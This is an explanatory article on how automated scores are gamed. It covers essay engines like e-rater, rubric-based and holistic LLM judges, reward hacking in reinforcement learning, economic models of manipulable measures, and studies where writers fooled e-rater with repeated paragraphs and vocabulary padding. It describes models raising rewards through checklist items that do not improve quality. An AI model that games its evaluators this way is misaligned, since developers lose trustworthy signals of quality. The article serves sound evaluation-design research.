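# Gaming and robustness of automated evaluation scores

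## How automated scores are made and what counts as gaming them

Automated scoring means using a computer program to mark written work. In 1966 the researcher Ellis Page showed that a program's marks could pass for those of human raters, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American body behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has scored essays with its own engine, e-rater, since 1999. Large language models now do much of this work. A model that developers instruct to grade exam answers, or the output of another AI system, is called an "LLM judge". Students want higher marks, and when a model's training depends on the mark, training pushes it towards outputs that score higher. In both cases, the score can rise without the work getting better. It is disputed whether explicit formulas and checklists are easier to exploit than an overall judgement, and the answer depends partly on how each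 kind of scorer turns a text into a number.

### One essay, four scorers

Suppose a 300-word essay, invented for this example, discusses whether a town should close its centre to cars. It takes a clear position, gives two reasons and ends with a short conclusion. The spelling and grammar are correct. But the essay never answers the obvious objection about deliveries, and one of its reasons rests on the false claim that no town with a car-free centre has ever lost a shop.

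An engine of the older kind starts by counting. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that reduces an essay to ten features, such as the rate of grammatical errors and the average length of words. The engine expresses each feature as a distance from the average essay, in standard deviations, and multiplies it by a fixed weight. It then adds up the results and rescales the total to the marking scale:

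score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Here each z is a standardised feature, each w is its weight, and a and b fit the total to a scale such as 1 to 6. The car essay should do reasonably well. Its false claim doesn't lower its score, because the formula has no term for truth. The features stand in for the qualities that a human rater cares about. Attali and Burstein recount that Page and Petersen called those qualities "trins" (for intrinsic) and the measurable approximations "proxes".

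A checklist replaces the counts with yes-or-no questions about content. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each question and label each by importance. The labels were converted to weights, for instance 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. An LLM judge assesses each item separately, and the score is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Suppose the checklist for the car essay has two essential items (takes a position, gives two reasons), one important item (answers an objection) and one optional item (has a conclusion). The essay fails only the objection item and scores 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.77. The false claim doesn't lower this score either, since no item covers accuracy. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research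 reports, calculates scores the same way, with weights chosen by human annotators. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source scoring framework, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point influences the verdict on the others.

An LLM judge can also score answers without a checklist. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues call Direct-Likert, the judge receives the question and the answer and returns one number from 1 to 10. The car essay's score is hard to predict because no written criterion determines whether the judge should mark it down for the false claim.

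Human holistic marking also produces a single overall score. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* defines holistic scoring for the GRE's writing section as a mark, on a six-point scale, for the overall quality of an essay in response to its task. A score from e-rater also contributes to the result. But human raters and automated engines reach their scores differently. In *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) describe human rating as a recursive process in which raters interpret the text, judge it against criteria, expectations and other essays, and go back over it. Engines usually compute a linear weighting instead. An attentive reader would probably notice the claim about shops, though a hurried one might miss it.

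### What is checked, and how the verdicts combine

Scorers differ in what they check and in how they combine separate verdicts into one mark. *Autorubric* follows the usual terms in education, where a holistic rubric yields one overall score and an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately. Those terms leave out a hybrid that is important in AI training, in which the judge works from written criteria but gives only an overall mark, so nobody can tell from the mark how much each criterion contributed. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call a weighted sum of the separate verdicts explicit aggregation. They used both. For the implicit form, they gave the judge the whole checklist, including importance labels, and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses the implicit form, with ratings from 1 to 5.

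A fixed scoring rule can still be designed in different ways. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes weighting, which rescales what each criterion contributes, from aggregation, which determines how the individual scores combine into a total. Additive aggregation sums the items, so strength on one can offset failure on another. Conjunctive aggregation gives credit for a group of items only if all of them are met. If "gives two reasons" and "answers an objection" form one such group, the car essay loses the credit for both and drops from 0.77 to 0.43, even though the judge's verdict on each item is unchanged.

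*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) varied the criteria and their presentation independently. With six hand-written checks, a judge passed 95.8% of correct reports when the checks formed a yes-or-no list and 97.9% when they were written as one paragraph for an overall judgement. With twelve machine-generated checks, it passed only 4.2% of correct reports in either format. The judge caught every flawed report in all of these versions, so the choice of checks determined how strict it was, and the format hardly mattered. A judge with no criteria was more lenient. Claude Sonnet passed all of the reports that had left out a finding, and Claude Opus passed 75% of them, since the instructions didn't mention completeness. The experiment did not test reports that a writer had tuned to the checks, and the list and paragraph formats could well produce different results on those.

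### Construct, gaming and their neighbours

A score can be too high only in relation to what it is meant to measure. Psychometricians call the quality that a test's designers want to measure the construct, which here is writing ability. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) names two threats to measuring the construct and holds that both are present in all assessments. Construct under-representation means that the assessment is too narrow and leaves out part of the quality. Barkaoui and Woodworth say that essay engines, for example, cannot measure whether the content is meaningful, the argument good or the rhetoric effective. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also vary with something outside the construct. It can lower a score, as when a test of subject knowledge demands difficult reading and poor readers get invalidly low marks. It can also raise a score,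 as when a candidate already knows the passage in a reading test and gets a mark that Messick calls "invalidly high".

Gaming exploits both weaknesses. A writer can raise the score with features irrelevant to the construct, such as length or rare words, and can neglect the parts of the construct that the score doesn't measure. *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014) calls this a construct-irrelevant response strategy. Hughes and Clesham (2024), quoted in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), define gaming as the use of such strategies to "misrepresent or obscure a test taker's true ability". That definition suits exam candidates, but a slightly wider one also covers AI models, where gaming means raising a score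 by means that do not improve the quality it is meant to measure.

The same motive can also lead to real improvement. A student who learns to structure essays because the engine rewards clear structure gets a higher score and also becomes a better writer. Nissenbaum (2023) notes that people judge such responses morally, calling some "gaming the system" and others "honest effort". The distinction depends on what belongs to the construct, which Messick calls a tricky and contentious issue. His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct of "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers adopted in 1989. Similarly, drilling the five-paragraph essay is improvement if the construct is orderly exposition, but closer to gaming if the construct is the ability to think a question through.

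Scorers also make errors when the writer is not trying to exploit them. Two trained raters often give the same essay different marks, and an engine may overrate an essay by someone who has never heard of the engine. Off-topic answers are a borderline case. Samant and colleagues do not strictly count them as gaming, because the candidate may have misread the question, typed into the wrong box or wanted to make mischief.

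Copying differs from gaming because a copied essay may fully deserve its mark as a piece of writing, and the deceit is about who wrote it. ETS therefore checks for copying separately from marking, using essay-similarity software and expert review. Memorised templates fall between copying and gaming. Samant and colleagues studied templates in the Pearson Test of English, an exam for learners. These are texts written by someone else, full of advanced vocabulary and connecting phrases, with gaps that the candidate fills with a few words from the question. They treat heavy use of templates as gaming because the text shows little of the candidate's own skill. It is not always clear whether an answer is templated. When two raters each labelled 4,000 answers as templated or not, they agreed on 77.25%, which the researchers attribute partly to answers that mix a template with a lot of authentic writing.

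### Why agreement with human marks is not enough

Developers usually validate a scoring engine by comparing its marks with human ones. Attali and Burstein did so with more than 25,000 essays, each marked by two trained readers, on 64 questions. In nine of ten testing programmes, the engine agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did. They warn against relying on such figures, because a scorer that uses only essay length can agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with one another.

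That is possible because, in ordinary timed essays, people who write well also tend to write more. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite one study in which length accounted for roughly 60% of the variance in e-rater scores and another that put the figure at 85% for IntelliMetric, a rival engine. They add that length is also among the strongest predictors of human ratings. Length is a usable proxy for quality as long as nobody pads. Once candidates learn that longer essays score higher, they can add empty sentences, and the link between length and quality weakens. The published agreement rate doesn't reveal this, since it comes from essays whose writers mostly weren't padding. A few gamed essays in the sample would barely change the rate. If 5 essays in 1,000 were fluent nonsense and the engine scored every one too high, exact agreement would fall by half a percentage point at most.

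In 1995, Page and Petersen listed this worry as the "defensive" objection, that an engine may succeed only so long as everyone writes in good faith. When Attali and Burstein reviewed the field eleven years later, they knew of only one published study that had tested the objection directly. High agreement with human raters is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as several researchers cited by Barkaoui and Woodworth have argued. Walsh and Ivan (2026) report in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that automated systems in educational testing commonly match or beat trained raters, but that researchers have frequently shown these systems to be vulnerable to irrelevant features and adversarial conditions.

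Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score. The model writes several answers to a question (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), a scorer gives each one a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Over many rounds, any habit that reliably raises the reward tends to spread, whether or not it makes the answers better. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls.

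In this setting, researchers often suspect holistic scorers of being easier to game. Gunjal and colleagues write that preference-based reward models, which learn from human choices between pairs of answers, tend to rely on length and formatting quirks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubric-based rewards as less prone to over-optimisation than preference-based reward models. Both remarks are background rather than findings, but they go against the idea that explicit rules must be easier to game.

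### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show under what conditions a scoring rule is exploitable, but not how exploitable a particular engine is. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that Higgins and Heilman tested three short-answer engines and concluded that an engine's susceptibility cannot be estimated from its design and configuration alone. Challenge studies, in which researchers invite people to fool an engine, can prove that a weakness exists. They provide little evidence of how many candidates would find it, and a failed attempt is weak evidence that the engine is safe. Records from live exams show what people do when something is at stake, but they contain only the gaming that was detected. Any claim about holistic judgement also requires a comparison with studies of human judges, because a trick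 that fools the engine may also fool a reader.

Scripted tests give the cleanest causal evidence. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), a patent held by ETS, describes a method that scores a set of answers, transforms each by program to imitate a gaming strategy, and scores them again. If the transformation adds nothing of value, any rise in the marks measures the engine's susceptibility to that strategy. Testers can only script the strategies they think of, and Cahill and colleagues concede that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything". Training experiments partly escape this limit, because optimisation can find exploits that nobody scripted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, trains models on a summed checklist, on grouped items and on one holistic score. Such experiments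 need a second, more trusted score to check whether quality rose with the reward, and that score may have blind spots of its own. Trials of countermeasures can show that a defence stops the tricks it was built for, though it wrongly flags some honest answers, but most trials are too short to show whether it also stops new tricks.

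## Why a known formula can be exploited

Anyone who knows the items on a checklist and their weights can work out what each item is worth. If item i has weight wᵢ, and the judge's verdict sᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the usual score is a normalised weighted sum:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Suppose a writer satisfies item i with probability pᵢ. The expected score is the same sum with each pᵢ in place of sᵢ, so making item i more likely by ten percentage points adds a tenth of that item's share of the total weight. This gain does not depend on how much work the item takes or on what else the answer contains. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as much as a reminder to stay hydrated. The first takes clinical reasoning and the second almost none, so a writer who only wants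 points has no reason to prefer the harder item.

### Buying back a missed decision

Suppose a checklist for grading replies to someone who reports chest pain has one decisive item, recognising an emergency and telling the person to call an ambulance, with weight 3. Nine easy items, such as mentioning rest or asking about medication, have weight 1 each, for a total of 12. Answer A meets the decisive item and three easy ones and scores 6/12. Answer B misses the decisive item but meets all nine easy ones and scores 9/12. Whoever set the weights gave the ambulance item the most weight because it mattered most, but B still scores higher because its six extra easy items add 6 points, while missing the decisive item loses only 3.

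The problem is worse when the decisive item takes longer than the easy ones. If recognising the emergency takes ten minutes of thought and each easy item takes one minute, a test-taker gains 0.025 of a mark per minute on the decisive item and about 0.083 on the easy ones, so someone short of time would write answer B.

With equal weights, even a very short checklist can favor the worse answer. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping items also give unintended extra weight to whatever they reward. In another of the paper's cases, three such items all reward the same recommendation, so an answer that makes it beats a more informative one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of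 longer hours.

The obvious fix is to give the decisive item more weight. A scores higher than B once that weight exceeds 6, the combined weight of the easy items that B meets and A misses. But the threshold rises whenever someone adds another such item, so a weight that is high enough for a list of ten items may be too low for a list of twenty.

Conjunctive aggregation instead changes the rule so that a group of items earns credit only if all of them are met. If the decisive item is grouped with two of the easy items that A meets, and the other seven easy items form groups of three and four, A completes only the first group and gets 5/12, losing credit for its third easy item. B completes the other two groups and gets 7/12. The gap narrows from 3/12 to 2/12, but B still scores higher because the group scores are added together, so credit from some groups can make up for failing another.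 A gate, which sets the whole score to zero when the decisive item fails, would put A ahead.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6/12 | 9/12 |
| Weighted sum, decisive item raised to weight 7 | 10/16 | 9/16 |
| Three groups, credit only for complete groups | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| Weighted sum with a gate on the decisive item | 6/12 | 0 |

The gate makes the score depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly fails A on the decisive item, A loses three twelfths under the plain sum but everything under the gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a milder "failure clause" that voids one group when the answer does something specific and harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

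Grouping also changes what each item pays. If the writer satisfies the items independently of one another, the expected credit for a group is its weight times the product of its items' probabilities. Making item i in group k more likely then raises the expected score at this rate:

rate for item i = (weight of group k / total weight) × (product of pⱼ over the other items j in group k)

Suppose the writer of the chest-pain replies satisfies each easy item with probability 0.9 and the decisive item with probability 0.1. The decisive item's rate rises from 0.25 under the plain sum to about 0.34 with grouping. An easy item in the same group drops from 0.083 to about 0.04, because the group will probably fail anyway. But in the group of four easy items, each item's rate nearly triples to about 0.24. Grouping therefore protects best when every group contains a hard item, since a group of only easy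 items gives the writer a large reward for completing it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the independence assumption idealised, and in real answers the items are likely to be correlated. A writer who recognises an emergency will probably also ask the right follow-up questions, so the chance of completing the group is higher than the product of the individual probabilities. The formula is still a useful guide to the direction of the incentive. In the paper's training experiments, grouping the same medical criteria recovered about a third of the quality lost under the weighted sum.

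### Work that the score cannot measure

A different problem arises when something important has no item. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this problem in employment contracts, where an employer wants several kinds of work but measures only some of them and bases part of the employee's pay on those measurements. In their leading example, critics argue that if teachers' pay depends on pupils' test scores, teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 having passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.

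In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which the employer can measure with some noise, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nobody can measure. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus of α₁ for each point of measured performance. When the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + a penalty for risk and noise)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on task 2 rises as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than one based only on the value of basic skills. For instance, if B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the numerator falls from 1 to 0.5. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much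 as basic skills (B₂ = 2), the numerator falls to zero. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

In one model, a homeowner hires a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The builder can move effort freely between the two, so any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from care. A flat fee is therefore the best contract, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that the builder enjoys working up to a point and will follow the owner's wishes on how to spend that effort.

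An exam board can come close to a flat fee by making less depend on the result. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, since a model can't learn from a flat reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy may transfer better. They find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only for the first. For scoring, that would mean rewarding spelling heavily in a spelling test and lightly in an essay.

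### When a formula can reward real work

A scoring rule gives people a reason to improve only if they can influence their scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a rule can encourage the kind of effort the evaluator wants. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, with constant or diminishing returns, and the evaluator sees only the features. The evaluator publishes a rule that turns features into a score, and the person chooses the mix of actions that scores highest.

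Their classroom example has two features, a test mark and a homework mark. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Studying is then the slower way to raise either mark alone. But matching the effect of one hour's study on both marks would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore weight the marks so that studying raises the overall grade fastest. If the marks rise in proportion to these units, any split that gives each mark between one third and two thirds of the grade works. If the grade depended only on the test, cheating would raise it fastest.

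If cheating and copying each contributed 5 units an hour instead of 3, the same effect would take only 48 minutes and no weights would work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no other rule would work either, as long as it never lowers the score when the features improve. In general, if any such rule can produce a given mix of effort, some weighted sum can too. They also give an efficient procedure for finding the weights.

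In this model, a more intricate way of combining the same features gives no extra protection, so a holistic reader can do better than a formula only by noticing something the formula doesn't receive, such as whether an argument is sound. The worked example above fits this pattern, even though yes-or-no items fall outside the model, because a weight of 7 puts A ahead just as the gate does. But to choose the right weights, the evaluator must know how much each action yields, including cheating, while a gate on a decisive item requires much less knowledge.

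### The case for formulas

The best evidence for explicit formulas comes from settings in which gaming was not the main concern. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared experts' case-by-case judgments with predictions from fixed rules that combined the data mechanically. In about twenty studies, the rules almost always matched or beat the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) repeated the comparison on 136 studies and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

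Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up variables with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than experts do. He also reviewed evidence that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements can outperform that expert, because it applies the expert's policy without lapses of attention. People still had to choose the variables, and Dawes thought they were good at this but bad at combining them. This is also an argument for having experts write a checklist and a formula add up the scores.

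The features that help a simple formula predict well can become weaknesses once people respond to it. Equal weights work well partly because good signs tend to occur together. If candidates who meet the easy items usually meet the hard, decisive one as well, almost any weights will rank them in roughly the right order. A writer who meets the easy items and skips the hard one breaks that association, and the choice of weights then matters a great deal. Consistency also makes a fixed formula easier to exploit, because a trick that works once will work every time, while an inconsistent human judge predicts less well but is harder to fool reliably.

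### Scores that people can change

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model what happens to a formula's accuracy when people respond to it. Applied to essays, each writer has an ability η, which is also the measurement that the engine would record if the writer did nothing special, and a separate gaming ability γ. The evaluator sees a measurement x and awards a mark of β × x plus a constant. The more sensitive the mark is to the measurement, the more people manipulate it:

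x = η + m × β × γ

where m is how easy the measurement is to manipulate in general. The evaluator wants marks as close as possible to η. If η and γ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, m is 1 and the constant corrects for any shift in the average, then the expected squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the cost of paying too little attention to real differences in ability, and the second is the cost of rewarding differences in gaming.

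An evaluator who fits the formula to honest essays will choose β = 1. Gaming then raises the error to 1, the same as if everyone received the average mark. A more careful evaluator gathers new essays, refits the formula and repeats this until the rule matches the data it produces, which happens at β ≈ 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best rule is less sensitive still, in this case β ≈ 0.59, with an error of about 0.29. Reducing β slightly from the refitted value barely worsens the mark's fit to the data, but it reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

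The evaluator has to commit to β = 0.59. A regression on essays written under that value will give about 0.74, and switching to it will bring back the gaming. Competition makes the commitment harder, because a college that plays down test scores on its own is at a disadvantage to colleges that use them fully, and it does little to change how students prepare.

In this example, the formula therefore keeps part of its advantage if its designer plans for manipulation. The model contains no human judge, so it does not test whether a formula would still beat an expert whom the same writers were trying to impress.

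When a formula has several inputs, repeated refitting may never settle on stable weights. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) includes a simulation of a linear rule based on three kinds of behaviour. An ordinary regression gave a squared error of 0.27 when nobody manipulated their behaviour and 3,961 when people did. With refitting, the weight on the first behaviour swung from 3.04 in the original rule to 0.06 after one refit, 3.11 after two and 0.12 after three. A plausible explanation is that people manipulate a heavily weighted behaviour, which makes it useless for prediction, then stop once refitting removes the weight, which makes it look useful again. After 1,000 refits, the error under manipulation was 11,612. The size of these errors depends on the simulation's assumptions about how hard each behaviour is to manipulate, so they don't indicate how large an essay engine's errors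 would be.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that a designer with several measurements should reduce the weights most on those that people can manipulate most easily. An essay engine, for example, would rely less on length. Their main result reverses, however, when gaming ability (γ) is a large enough part of what the evaluator wants to know. With m = 1 and uncorrelated abilities, this happens once γ makes up more than about 38% of the target. Skill at preparing for a test may predict how well a student will prepare for later courses, and a college that values this enough should make its decisions more sensitive to the test. The result can also reverse if the evaluator wants the effort for its own sake. Both exceptions depend on how broadly the evaluator defines what the score should measure.

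The model also implies that gaming doesn't reduce accuracy if everyone is equally good at it, because all the measurements shift by the same amount and the evaluator can subtract it. Information is lost because some people have more coaching, more time or fewer scruples than others.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Economists ask how people will respond to a particular rule, whereas Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a higher proxy score can ever go with worse results. They study reinforcement learning, in which a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

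One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms are equally valuable and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth more together. A proxy that weights the rooms equally can also fail. When the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable. But when the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, higher than the kitchen alone. As with the chest-pain checklist, overlooking details is safe as long as they don't add up to more than something the proxy counts.

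The robot has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can instead vary its behaviour continuously, for example by choosing actions at random with adjustable probabilities, then any unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Roughly, this is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. When two linear functions slope in different directions, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls, and a continuous set of policies allows movement in that direction. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum does not avoid the problem.

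A useful, unhackable proxy does exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which is that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they did, any reward that distinguished between the policies could only rank them in one order or its reverse. A language model chooses its words from adjustable probabilities, so the continuous case seems the closer match, although the proofs cover only finite environments.

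The result applies to any reward of this form, whether a person wrote it down or a model learned it from examples. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". A holistic LLM judge is not exempt just because it is harder to write out as a formula.

But their definition is strict, and they acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". It counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, even if training would never reach them. It also counts harmless reversals, such as a policy that would do enormous good but scores badly on the proxy. They cite an empirical study that optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward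 are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, a model that learns to pad its answers without making them worse has not hacked its reward, although it has gamed the score.

### Whether hiding the rule helps

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping the weights secret is a robust way to prevent gaming. Information leaks out as people observe the decisions, and secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

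In Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage from gaming depends on how easily people can manipulate the measurement, multiplied by how much they differ in gaming ability. Secrecy should make manipulation harder, but if a coaching company works out the rule and sells it to some candidates, the differences in gaming ability grow. A partly leaked rule could then produce less accurate marks than a published rule that everyone exploits to the same degree.

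Keeping the checklist secret offers even less protection against a model in training. The model doesn't need to see it, because each score the model receives carries information about what is rewarded, and thousands of scores carry a lot.

Randomness is more promising in theory, depending on what is random. Drawing items at random from a known list, with equal chances and a fixed denominator, keeps each item's average contribution to the score proportional to its weight, so answer B would still beat answer A on average. Other designs can do better. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which randomised rewards reduce gaming and improve effort when a job has several tasks. They also cite Braverman and Garg's argument that random decisions can make a pass-or-fail rule more accurate. Trials are needed to show whether hidden or varied criteria work in practice.

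Most of these models also assume that people know more than exam candidates are likely to know. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting people misunderstand both the rule and how their actions affect the features. The people in its model also aim for a good chance of passing, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always pursue the highest score. Many exam candidates presumably want only to pass.

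The assumption that the evaluator knows about gaming in advance is harder to relax. Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher knows every way to cheat and how much each one yields, and Frankel and Kartik's designer knows how widely gaming ability varies. A real evaluator usually learns of a trick after somebody has used it. Skalse and colleagues avoid the assumption by considering every policy, including those nobody has thought of, so their theorem cannot distinguish a proxy that training would quickly exploit from one it would never exploit.

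## People asked to fool essay-scoring engines

Since about 2000, researchers and critics have tried to get high scores for bad essays from essay-scoring engines. Most of the tricks that worked exploited what the engines count.

### What the engines count

Ellis Page's 1966 essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, already relied on measurable stand-ins for quality. Page reasoned that students with better diction probably use rarer words, so the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones can stand in for diction. Les Perelman, a critic of essay engines who directed writing programmes at MIT, quotes this example in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020).

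Developers then decide how much each count should matter, usually by running a regression on a few hundred essays that people have already marked. The regression finds the weights that bring the total closest to the human marks. A feature gets a large weight if it goes along with high marks in that sample, whether or not it makes an essay good.

The first version of e-rater drew on more than 60 features, and a regression picked the most predictive ones for each set of essays. Attali and Burstein cut the list to ten for version 2, and they described the features in enough detail for a writer to see what raises a score. Four of the ten are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The engine adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, which avoids zeros but also favors longer essays. An error-free essay of 1,000 words has a rate of 0.001, while one of 250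 words has a rate of 0.004, so the longer essay scores better on these features.

The organisation feature compares the essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion, and gives no credit for extra main points. The development feature is the average length of these parts. Two features measure vocabulary, one by how rare the words are and the other by their average length in letters. The last two compare the essay's words with those in earlier essays that received each mark on the same question.

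Organisation and development generally carry the most weight. Organisation alone accounts for 22% of the total in the model for TOEFL essays and 33% in the model for seventh-grade essays. Word rarity and word length each account for at most about a tenth, and the two topic features average 15% together. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found that ETS could drop the topic features from the GRE model with little effect on its correlation with a human reader's marks, which fell from 0.80 to 0.79 on one type of essay and from 0.79 to 0.76 on the other. They concluded that content had not mattered much to the human marks either.

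Perelman compares using such measures to judging how much a stranger has read by the bookshelves in their house. Someone with three walls of books has probably read a lot, but an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

### Twenty-seven writers against e-rater

ETS organised the first published challenge to e-rater, before version 2 existed. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. The 27 participants included undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors, ETS's own assessment specialists and the coordinator of a university language centre. The researchers told them how e-rater worked in general, which techniques it used and which cue words counted.

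Each writer received two GRE questions. For each question, the researchers asked for one essay that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate, along with the writer's reasons. They collected 63 essays. Two trained readers scored every essay on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, with 0 for an off-topic answer. The readers knew the general aim of the study but not what each writer intended.

In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (2000), the same team had already measured agreement between automated and human scores on GRE essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were not trying to fool the scoring engine.

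| Marks within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Essays written to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a human reader | 93% | 65% |

The two readers still largely agreed on how to rank the trick essays. Their marks correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 on the ordinary essays. E-rater's scores correlated with the two readers' marks at only 0.42 and 0.37.

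The writers found it much easier to raise a score than to lower one. They expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26, 20 of them by at least one point and eight of those by two or more. The other six were half a point too high, which can happen whenever the readers differ by a point and e-rater matches the higher mark. The writers expected e-rater to underrate 24 essays, and it underrated 10, six of them by a point or more. They made no prediction for the remaining nine.

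Part of this imbalance may come from e-rater overrating most of the batch rather than from the writers' skill. Predictions of a high score would then usually come true, and predictions of a low score would usually fail. The version that the team had studied in 2000 gave fewer very low and very high marks than human readers, which would lift weak essays towards the middle. The study had no comparison group of equally weak essays written in good faith, which would have separated the two effects.

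Engines do underrate some writing. According to Perelman, Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automated scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines, and it earned only 2s and 3s. Lincoln's speech was not an answer to an exam question, though, so the low scores are weaker evidence against the engines than they seem.

The two tricks that produced the widest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers' both relied on repetition. One was to paste in the same paragraphs several times. The other was to repeat a single paragraph with a slightly different first sentence, a few new key words and the remaining sentences reordered. E-rater also overrated essays that were badly reasoned, rambling or beside the point, as long as they contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

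At least one school pupil found a similar weakness without a briefing from ETS. FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* describes how Zachary VanDerwerker, whose mother campaigned for test reform in Virginia, gave his school's new ETS scoring system eight paragraphs. The first repeated a sentence about wanting to see if the program worked. He got a four, the highest score. This is one anecdote from an advocacy group, but it weakens the claim that only experts can fool such a system.

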